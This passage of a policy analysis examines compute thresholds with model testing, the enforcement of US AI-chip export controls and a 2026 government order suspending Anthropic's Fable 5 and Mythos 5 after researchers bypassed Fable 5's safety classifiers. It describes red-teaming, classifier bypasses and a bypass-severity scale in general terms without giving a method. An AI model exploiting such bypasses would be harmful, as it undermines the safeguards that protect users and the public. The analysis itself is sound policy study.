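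Later work mostly keeps the threshold and adds tests. Pistillo and colleagues call it a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, and want a procedure for updating it. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between compute and capability has weakened, but still consider compute the best measure available before deployment. Ansari would keep thresholds as a first screen and have separate rules for what happens when people run a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute rather than evaluations as the trigger for a pause, because evaluations can miss unknown risks, but also proposes using test results to adjust the threshold over time.

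Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what happens to a model above the threshold. If the model only has to be tested, compute can be a rough stand-in for danger, because the developer of a harmless model loses only some time and money. Under a hard cap, the threshold alone decides whether the model can be trained. The Sanders–Casar bill's temporary cap is roughly half the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. A developer could comply with that cap and still use three more years of algorithmic progress to train a model considerably better than GPT-4. Hooker's objections are much stronger against a hard cap than against Heim and Koessler's use of thresholds.

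### A two-stage screen

A hypothetical example shows what tests could add to a compute threshold. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the threshold flags 50 models, 16 of which are dangerous. Then 32 per cent of the flagged models are dangerous, and the threshold misses the other 4 dangerous models.

Evaluators then test the 50 flagged models with a test that is right 90 per cent of the time for both dangerous and harmless models. On average, it flags 14.4 of the 16 dangerous models and 3.4 of the 34 harmless ones, so about 18 models are flagged and 81 per cent of them are dangerous. The two stages together miss an average of 5.6 dangerous models: the 4 below the compute threshold and 1.6 that wrongly pass the test.

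The table compares the compute threshold with some alternatives, using the same test. In the last row, better algorithms and distillation have moved six more dangerous models below the threshold.

| Screen | Models tested | Models restricted | Share of these that are dangerous | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone | 0 | 50 | 32% | 4 |
| Threshold, then test | 50 | 17.8 | 81% | 5.6 |
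| Test of every model | 1,000 | 116 | 16% | 2 |
| Lower threshold (flags 200, of which 19 are dangerous), then test | 200 | 35.2 | 49% | 2.9 |
| Weakened threshold (flags 50, of which 10 are dangerous), then test | 50 | 13 | 69% | 11 |

Testing all 1,000 models would lead to restrictions on 98 harmless ones, because a 10 per cent error rate produces many false alarms when nearly all the models are harmless. The test is more useful when applied only to models above the compute threshold, because dangerous models are common in that group. This also cuts the number of tests to 50.

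Adding the test to the threshold makes the restriction fairer and less burdensome, but it also lets 1.6 more dangerous models through. If restricting a harmless model counts as a loss of 1 and missing a dangerous one as a loss of L, the total loss is 34 + 4L with the threshold alone and 3.4 + 5.6L with the test added. The test is therefore worth adding only if L is below about 19, even before counting what the test itself costs. Someone who thinks that one missed model could kill a great many people would set L far higher and, on these numbers, would prefer to restrict all 50.

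Better evaluation changes that result. If evaluators run two tests whose errors are independent, and clear a model only when it passes both, an average of 0.16 of the 16 dangerous models above the line get through, and about 6.5 harmless models remain restricted. This does better than the threshold alone for any L up to about 170. Real tests may share blind spots, which would make the second test less useful. Still, a weak test can leave people less safe than no test, which is a fairly direct reason to invest in evaluation before relying on it to release models from a restriction.

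The first premise is therefore too strong. A threshold without evaluation can still cover most dangerous models, as long as compute and danger remain linked. Evaluation mainly helps identify the harmless models above the threshold. It can also show what kind of danger a model poses, and so whether to guard its weights, limit its users or stop its training.

Testing only the flagged models cannot catch dangerous models below the threshold. Even with a perfect test, the two-stage screen would miss 4 of them, or 10 if the threshold had weakened. Random checks would hardly help. If evaluators picked 50 of the 950 models below the threshold at random, they would find 0.2 dangerous ones on average and raise five false alarms.

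Officials would do better with some other clue about which models to examine, such as training on biological data, a report of misuse or an unexpectedly high test score. One study in the European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a method that could reveal unexpectedly high scores. It uses a statistical technique to condense a model's results on many benchmarks into a few numbers, which officials could compare with those of the most advanced models. This would identify a small model with strong general abilities, but probably not a narrow one like ESM3.

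The EU can already designate such models, but it has to decide what to look for. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk.

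## Enforcing limits on chips and training

The second premise is that somebody must enforce a restriction, which takes oversight capacity. Even a well-aimed rule achieves little if people can profit by ignoring it. US export controls on AI chips are a good test of this premise because they have been in force since October 2022, cover physical goods that inspectors can count, and depend heavily on one small agency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

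### When evasion pays

Smugglers face the same calculation as the firms in Immordino and Pagano's model. Evasion does not pay if

chance of being caught × penalty ≥ gain

For example, suppose a smuggler stands to gain $10 million and the penalty is $50 million. The chance of being caught must be at least 20 per cent to deter the smuggler, because 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million. If the authorities also confiscate the $10 million, a smuggler who is caught ends up $60 million worse off than one who gets away, so a chance of about 17 per cent is enough.

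A government with few inspectors could try to make up for a low chance of detection with very high penalties. BIS has moved some way in that direction. Its penalties, including criminal ones, rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed exports. This was the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). With a penalty of twice the sale value, the chance of detection needed to deter a smuggler is half the profit margin. A smuggler who keeps 40 per cent of the sale price as profit would need to face a 20 per cent chance of detection, and one who keeps 10 per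 cent would need to face a 5 per cent chance.

High fines deter only people who can pay them. Prosecutors say that Hao Global, a Texas company at the centre of one smuggling case, was a shell with almost no assets. Individuals can also face up to 20 years in prison, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), but only if the authorities can arrest them. Large companies have much more to lose, and they account for most of the total value of penalties. A single $95 million settlement with Cadence, which makes chip-design software, made up 88 per cent of the administrative penalties that BIS imposed in the 2025 fiscal year. The jump in penalties is therefore weak evidence of how likely smugglers are to be caught.

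The model also assumes that people know they are breaking the rule. Applied Materials' compliance staff used a legal test that does not appear in the export regulations. BIS said that the small American export-control team at Bosch, a German manufacturer, lacked the expertise to handle a new rule. The threat of a large fine may persuade companies to hire better lawyers, but clear official guidance, which also takes staff to produce, would have helped too.

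Fines under AI training laws can also be too small to deter developers. California's SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million for violations. If a developer could save $10 million by ignoring one of its duties, the fine alone would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. The developer might still obey to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits.

### How many chips get through

There is no official count of smuggled chips. The best-known estimate is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

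Grunewald and Fist reached this figure by collecting known cases, mostly from six news outlets, and building a probabilistic model that extrapolates from them and allows for doubts about the reports. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, which implied a total of roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

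The estimate is therefore better evidence that smuggling was large than of how large it was. In October 2023 the same two researchers' median forecast for 2024 was 12,500 smuggled chips, and their later median was 11 times as high. An April 2026 estimate by Epoch AI is higher still, at between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 together, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. Those chips would account for roughly a fifth of the computing power that China obtained from smuggling, legal imports and its own factories combined.

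Prosecutions give firmer evidence, but about far fewer chips. Dennis counts four federal cases between November 2025 and October 2026, involving eleven people charged and about $974 million in chips, servers and payments. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts five cases and 14 defendants. The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors allege that a South-East Asian company ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. The indictment does not charge Super Micro, which says the alleged conduct broke its rules. One defendant pleaded guilty in November 2026, another has pleaded not guilty, and a third remains at large.

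These figures allow a rough estimate of how often smuggling leads to prosecution. Grunewald and Fist cite an order of 2,400 H100s, supplied in servers, for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, $974 million would buy about 19,500 chips, or 1 to 7 per cent of Epoch AI's range for 2024 and 2025. Newer chips cost more, the cases do not match those two years exactly, and investigators may know of shipments that have not yet led to charges. One more large case could raise the share considerably. On present figures, the share is well below the 20 per cent in the example.

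Inspections can miss diverted servers. According to EconoTimes, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real ones were already in China. The indictment also describes people changing serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection. If inspectors visit 30 per cent of buyers and detect a third of the diversions at those sites, a diversion has a 10 per cent chance of being caught.

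### The agency that enforces the controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules, decides on licence applications and investigates violations for many goods besides AI chips, including firearms and aircraft parts. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* reported an average of 26 cases and 19 leads for each enforcement officer. In a year of 230 working days, that leaves about five days for each case or lead. The bureau had reason to stress its workload in a request for money, but its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, also told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*.

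Congress has increased the bureau's budget, but by less than the administration requested. The table shows the budget for each fiscal year, which begins on 1 October of the previous year.

| Fiscal year and stage | Budget | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | $191 million | 585 |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | 830 |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million | – |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | 1,077 |
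| 2027, Senate committee draft | $414.2 million | – |

The enacted figure for 2026 and the 2027 request come from Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The 1,077 positions are the proposed total for the whole bureau, although some law firms have described them as additions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide 92 per cent of the request. The bill's text, the committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a draft on 12 November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund. The House committee had passed its own version in May by 32 to 28. According to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026), Congress would probably rely on temporary funding into the autumn or longer.

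Much of the new money would go to investigators and to officers stationed abroad. The request includes 290 more agents and would raise the number of export control officers overseas from 25 to over 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. In an end-use check, an official verifies that the approved buyer has the goods and is using them as agreed. BIS completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. Officers based abroad did about 88 per cent of them, or about 65 for each of the 25 officers.

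The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had few officers in the regions that mattered most for controlling chips. In mid-2025, one officer was responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australia (Dorsey, 2025, *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*). Grunewald and Fist counted six for all of East, South and South-East Asia. They add that Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. More officers could check more warehouses in Malaysia, but they would still have trouble finding chips that had reached a Chinese data centre.

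The bureau also has to keep its staff. Its head count fell by 101, or 19 per cent, between 2024 and early 2026, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by TTNews as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Turnover among the staff who write rules and review licences was nearly 20 per cent, and at least 15 licensing officers had left. A person familiar with the bureau said that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked, and that the bureau aimed to add 100 staff by July. New recruits need time to learn how to recognise a false end-user certificate or assess a new chip.

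### Funding and willingness to enforce

Money does not help much if officials won't use their powers. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, unnamed sources allege that 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips stalled inside the Commerce Department in 2025, and that frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI. A spokesman for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called any claim that he had interfered "completely false."

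The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add to it without winning a criminal case. Yet the Federal Register, the government's official journal, shows no additions between October 2025 and November 2026, even though former officials told CBS News that enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in South-East Asia.

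The bureau was slow to list Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspected of diverting chips. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and visited the company with Singaporean officials in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. BIS did not add the company to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Investigators had therefore identified the suspect at least 17 months before the government listed it, although listing is one of the government's quickest tools. The delay may have had good reasons, such as protecting a criminal investigation, but a shortage of inspectors does not explain it.

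RedState also repeats The Atlantic's report that the department moved BIS agents to the secretary's security detail, typically three or four at a time out of fewer than 200. The department said the assignments were temporary and cited serious threats against him. The moves took about 2 per cent of the agents, so the effect on enforcement was probably small, although nobody has established whether they harmed any cases.

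This matters for the second premise because oversight capacity includes authority as well as staff. The department that allegedly let cases lapse was also asking Congress for hundreds more agents. If the allegations are true, those agents would uncover more smuggling, but the number of smugglers punished might hardly change. On 20 November 2026, the department's inspector general opened an evaluation of BIS's oversight of advanced chips, which could help show whether the bureau lacks resources or will. In the summer, the same office had found that BIS was not doing enough to keep American goods from reaching China, Russia and other destinations, according to The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Goon's Shocking Secret Bodyguard Move Exposed*.

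### Delayed licences

A staff shortage can also make a restriction stricter than intended. Most export controls require a licence rather than ban sales completely, so someone has to review each application. If reviewers fall behind, they delay sales that the government would have approved.

Licences to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Semiconductor Industry Association member data reported by TTNews. The bureau averaged 38 days across all licences in the 2023 fiscal year, when it approved 85 per cent of applications, but the two averages cover different sets of licences. The association, which represents companies that want faster approval, told the Commerce Department in a letter that billions of dollars in exports had been delayed.

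The number of licences the bureau processed fell by about 25 per cent in 2025. A person familiar with its operations attributed this partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 per cent fall in applications. But if the bureau had been keeping up with applications before, these falls would mean that it processed only about 88 for every 100 it received and left the other 12 in the queue.

The backlog had other causes besides staffing. Officials suspended licence processing for months in early 2025, according to one person familiar with the matter, and several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every licence. The person familiar with the bureau's operations acknowledged that the administration had taken more control but denied that this caused a backlog. Adding reviewers would not shorten the queue much if every file had to wait for Kessler.

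Delaying a harmless sale does not reduce risk. It can increase risk if the buyer turns to a supplier that the US government can't supervise, or if exporters' complaints lead politicians to weaken the whole system. Delays also need a different remedy from smuggling. *More Guards, No Guides* found nothing in the bureau's 2027 request about clearing the backlog or improving guidance, although Kessler's testimony mentioned engineers who would help with licence reviews.

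Meanwhile, the demand for reviewers has grown. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power extended licensing to five more countries. It can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them to serve restricted customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Allowing some sales to China also adds work. Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) points out that narrower controls need more monitoring, because officials must ensure that permitted chips go only to approved users. Under a complete ban, any controlled chip found in China is evidence of a violation, but once some sales are legal, an inspector also needs to know which chip it is, who bought it and how they are using it.

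### Whether leaky controls still work

This evidence does not show that the chip controls have failed. Their benefit is in the purchases they prevent, which are harder to notice than smuggling. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. Most of the rest came from Huawei's chips and Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip that was legal to export at the time. Without the controls, Chinese companies could have bought better chips openly and in bulk.

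The important unknown is how much they would have bought. Suppose China obtains 100 units of computing power legally or from its own factories and smuggles in another 25, which is Epoch AI's ratio. If it would have acquired 250 units without the controls, they have halved the total. They forbade 150 units and prevented 125 of them, so compliance is 83 per cent. If it would have acquired only 140 units, the controls have prevented just 15 of the 40 they forbade, and compliance is 38 per cent. The smuggling estimate is the same in both cases. (This treats China's own production as fixed, although the controls have probably encouraged it.)

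Of 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to Grunewald and Fist. This suggests that Chinese developers would have bought many more American chips if they could. It also shows that they got enough of them to train the other 20 models, by buying before the controls, buying permitted versions, renting or smuggling.

The evidence on cost is weaker. In *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025), an Nvidia spokesman says it is very hard to build a data centre from smuggled chips, which the company will not repair or support. This is plausible, but Nvidia had an interest in playing down the smuggling of its products, and the Super Micro indictment alleges diversion on a scale that would fill a large facility. Prices suggest that the controls did not create a severe shortage,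 since Chinese buyers should then have been paying a large premium. Grunewald and Fist report that smuggled chips cost not much more than legal ones in the United States, and that buyers waited weeks, not months.

Outside evaluators' tests of Chinese models can help show whether export controls on chips are slowing Chinese developers, because computing power is only a means to more capable AI. A tester could give Chinese and American models the same unpublished tasks and work out how many months behind the Chinese models are. If the best Chinese model matched an American model released eight months earlier, and a year later the gap had grown to 14 months, that would be some evidence that the controls are slowing Chinese developers. A steady or shrinking gap would be evidence against it. Developers' own scores are less useful, because developers choose which results to publish and may have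 trained their models on the questions.

Such tests can't isolate the effect of chips. A Chinese company can narrow the capability gap through better algorithms, by training on the outputs of American models, or by renting chips abroad, and it can fall behind because of bad management. Testers would learn more by combining the gap with estimates of the compute each model used. If Chinese models were eight months behind but used a tenth of the compute, the controls might be restricting chips as intended but doing little for security. Examining models may also reveal whether they were trained on banned chips. CBS News reports that a former OpenAI researcher claimed in November 2026 to have found forensic evidence that leading Chinese models were trained on banned Nvidia chips. Other researchers would need to confirm the method before prosecutors relied on it.

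Officials need almost no model testing to apply a chip control, but they need a good deal of it to find out whether the control is worth keeping. CAISI, the federal testing office, is in the same department as BIS and could do this testing.

### Registries and checks built into hardware

To enforce limits on training, a regulator also has to know that a training run is taking place. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that developers could hide large training runs from regulators. It also finds that the cost of hiding them depends on the monitoring regime, and that registries, inspections and whistleblowers would raise that cost.

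A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Grunewald and Fist propose a first version, in which companies would notify BIS whenever they export a controlled chip, re-export it from another country or transfer it to a new owner. An inspector who found a chip in the wrong place could then use its serial number to identify the last registered owner. A regulator could also use the records to find where enough chips had accumulated for a large training run. Grunewald and Fist say BIS could create this requirement under its existing powers, so the main obstacles are getting political support and staff to keep the records. The November rule requires monthly reports from some chip recipients, which provide part of the information a registry would hold.

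Smugglers can file false entries in a chip registry, and location checks are meant to catch them. One method is to time a signal. A trusted computer in Singapore sends a chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature made with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A round trip to southern China, about 2,500 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 25 milliseconds. Network delays can also slow a reply, so one slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has been moved, but a chip that never replies quickly warrants a visit. The signature is also much harder to fake than the stickers in the Super Micro indictment.

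In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist recommended that chip designers add location checks through software, and suggested that BIS could make regular checks a condition of export licences. Location checks were therefore further from use than a registry, which mainly needs a rule and a database. Checks required only for new exports would also miss chips already smuggled to China.

The main benefit of location checks would be to direct inspectors to the sites most likely to have diverted chips. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 foreign sites have controlled chips, 20 of them have diverted some, and BIS can visit 50. If BIS picks sites at random, each smuggler's chance of being caught is at most 5 per cent, and doubling the number of inspectors would raise that limit only to 10 per cent. But if chips from 40 sites fail a location check, and 16 of those sites are guilty, inspectors can visit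 all 40 and reach 80 per cent of the smugglers. Better information could therefore do more for deterrence than doubling the number of inspectors.

Rewards for informants could work in a similar way. Grunewald and Fist recommend copying the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. They say the programme has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. An employee who knows that a warehouse is full of dummy servers can tell investigators more than a routine visit would. In April 2025, senators introduced a bill for such a programme.

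Location checks can't show who is using a chip or what for. A chip in Malaysia would pass a location check even if a Chinese company were using it remotely to train a model. To detect this, officials need records of the data centre's customers, which suppliers are expected to obtain under the November rule. Enforcing a limit on training would also require someone to distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same chips. The delay over Megaspeed suggests that even perfect detection won't stop violations unless officials are free to act on it.

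## Limits on who may use a model

The third premise is that a restriction must cover the dangerous activity wherever it occurs. A deployment limit restricts who may use a finished model. It can bar people who would have done no harm. It can also miss the source of the danger, which may be someone using a rival's model, a customer with a false name, or the company that built the model.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

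On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic passes the request to a less capable model. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to IBM's *Anthropic launches most powerful AI model yet, with new safety guardrails*.

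Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

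On 12 June officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior White House official says the administration spent hours begging the company to cooperate, while a person close to Anthropic says the government set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat.

That afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even if nothing leaves the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

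Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, but Anthropic was still discussing with the government which other partners could have Mythos 5, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The order applied only to foreigners, but it cut off everyone because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. Nationality is also a poor guide to danger. If Anthropic had been able to tell them apart, an American criminal could still have used Fable 5, while a foreign engineer at Anthropic could not have used it to repair the safeguards. Within two weeks, in a letter of 26 June, the government dropped the nationality test for approved organisations and based access on a user's employer instead. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's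 Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter as covering those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

### The testing behind the order

Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the British institute did find partial bypasses in the launch version, in what it called interim results from a compressed testing window. Anthropic had said publicly that narrow bypasses would turn up. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had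 approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

It is much less clear what testing supported the order. Reuters reported that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* says he gave no basis for the restrictions, though the letter cited laws on that kind of use. Both reports could be accurate if the letter named a type of danger but no technical finding. Anthropic says that by the evening of 12 June it had received only verbal evidence. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, had been shown Amazon's findings, and that officials felt they had "proof".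 This does not show that the NSA was asked to repeat the experiment.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered questions in Congress about the order on 14 July. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that a phone call had prompted it and said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the ..." Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said CAISI, the federal testing centre in the same department, was responsible for assessment. He also said the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to, because a letter imposing a licence requirement follows a different procedure from a licence application.

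His answer does not make clear whether CAISI assessed the bypass before the letter went out. CAISI appears to have tested Fable 5 shortly before the shutdown, according to Transformer, but testing the model in general does not amount to testing Amazon's finding. Kessler's prepared statement for the hearing, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), mentions neither the order nor CAISI. According to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026), Kessler told the hearing that the restrictions were a step towards government-wide standards for reviewing advanced models. If so, officials issued the order before they had settled the standards for such a decision.

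More is known about the testing behind the withdrawal, although nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. The company trained a new classifier that, by its own measurement, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong." Anthropic's statement gives no method or score for that assessment. Jacobs's *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* describes both tests as part of the negotiations over restoring access.

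If the paraphrase is fair, CAISI thought well of the safeguards that the government had found inadequate in June. Outsiders can't check this because CAISI's results are not public. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says that officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June didn't base the withdrawal on a test result either. As quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), it listed Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. But he said on social media that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026).

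### Precaution or overreach

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), a short analysis by an export lawyer, sets out a case for each side. On the first reading, officials had reason to think a model with dangerous abilities was exposed, so they quickly stopped access as a precaution and left the technical argument for later. Anthropic had declined to withdraw the model voluntarily. Eighteen days after the order, Anthropic had a stronger classifier, a promise of closer government testing and a plan to monitor reports of new bypasses around the clock.

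On the second reading, the government shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users on weak evidence. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws that Amazon's report said Fable 5 had found. In the one case where Fable 5 also showed how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's report through Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

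Anthropic's comparison with other models matters most, because it addresses whether attackers who lose Fable 5 can switch to another model. If they can do the same work equally well with a model still on sale, they can do as much harm as before, so the order achieves nothing against them and takes a useful tool from defenders. If Fable 5 with the bypass could do things no other public model could, the order provided real protection. Anthropic made the comparison itself and had a great deal of money at stake in the result.

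The new classifier is the best-known result of the order, but it does not settle whether the order reduced risk. Blocking a technique reduces risk only if the technique led to something dangerous. Anthropic maintains that this technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which the safeguards had been blocking out of caution.

The precautionary reading can hold even if Anthropic is right about the bypass, because nobody could be sure of that on 12 June. Suppose closing a model does its users 1 unit of harm a day, and leaving it open does 100 units a day if the bypass is serious. If officials put the chance of a serious bypass at 5 per cent, the expected harm from leaving the model open is 5 units a day, which is more than the harm from closing it, so they should close it. If tests then lower the chance to 0.5 per cent, the expected harm falls to half a unit a day, and they should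 reopen it. The precaution does 2 units of harm if the tests take two days, and 18 if they take 18 days.

On these invented numbers, it was right to close the model with little evidence, but wasteful to keep it closed because there was no quick test. Evaluators help in such a case mostly by shortening the shutdown. This does not mean that a government without evaluators should never act.

The order may also have had a reason that had little to do with the bypass. One person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If Chinese access was the real concern, Anthropic's argument about the bypass only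 partly addresses it, and the strength of Fable 5's classifiers was never the main issue.

House members from both parties wrote to the administration on 18 June to ask why it had acted (Duncan 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*). The records in this table would answer much of that question.

| Record | Finding that would favour precaution | Finding that would favour overreach |
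|---|---|---|
| Officials' written assessment from 12 June | Someone in government had tested the bypass and judged it serious | Officials had only a company's report and some phone calls |
| Independent comparison of Fable 5, using the bypass, with other public models | Fable 5 could do harmful things the others could not | The others did as well |
| Anthropic's usage logs for 9 to 12 June | Attackers were using the bypass or close to finding it | Only researchers had used it |
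| CAISI's results for the old and new safeguards | The old ones let dangerous requests through and the new ones did not | Both blocked dangerous requests about equally well |
| Intelligence on foreign access to Mythos | It was credible, and Anthropic could not have stopped the access by closing accounts | It was weak, or closing one account would have been enough |

Some of this evidence can be lost over time. Anthropic required customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate bypasses. Unless somebody preserved the logs from the first days after release, they may have been deleted before Kessler testified.

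A standing procedure would routinely create most of these records. CNAS (2026) recommends that the government track the balance between attacks and defences, collect reports of new bypasses in one place, grade their severity and base its response on the grade. Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale. Testers score a bypass on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. If the first score is zero, the grading stops and the finding is classed as informational. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would probably have been graded at or near that level, which is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to settle the scale. Applying it would also require skilled testers with access to several companies' models.

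The order's legal basis was also weak. An expert cited by Reuters said it was the first use of a power in a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Customers use these models remotely, and other experts said that export rules do not control remote access. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground." Anthropic complied within hours, so no court has had to rule on the order. Another company might sue, so a government that relies on such a power cannot be sure of having it when a model really is dangerous.

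### Staged release and its gatekeepers

Staged release is a less restrictive kind of deployment limit. The developer gives a new model to a few vetted users, watches what they do with it, and widens access as it gains confidence or improves the safeguards. For models with hacking abilities, the aim is to let defenders find and repair flaws in their software before attackers have a comparable tool.

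Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for limiting who may use a model. In April 2026 the company gave an earlier Mythos model to 12 launch partners, all US technology or financial companies whose systems support critical infrastructure. It added some 40 American software companies after consulting US security agencies. Later it gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, which officials approved. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 others.

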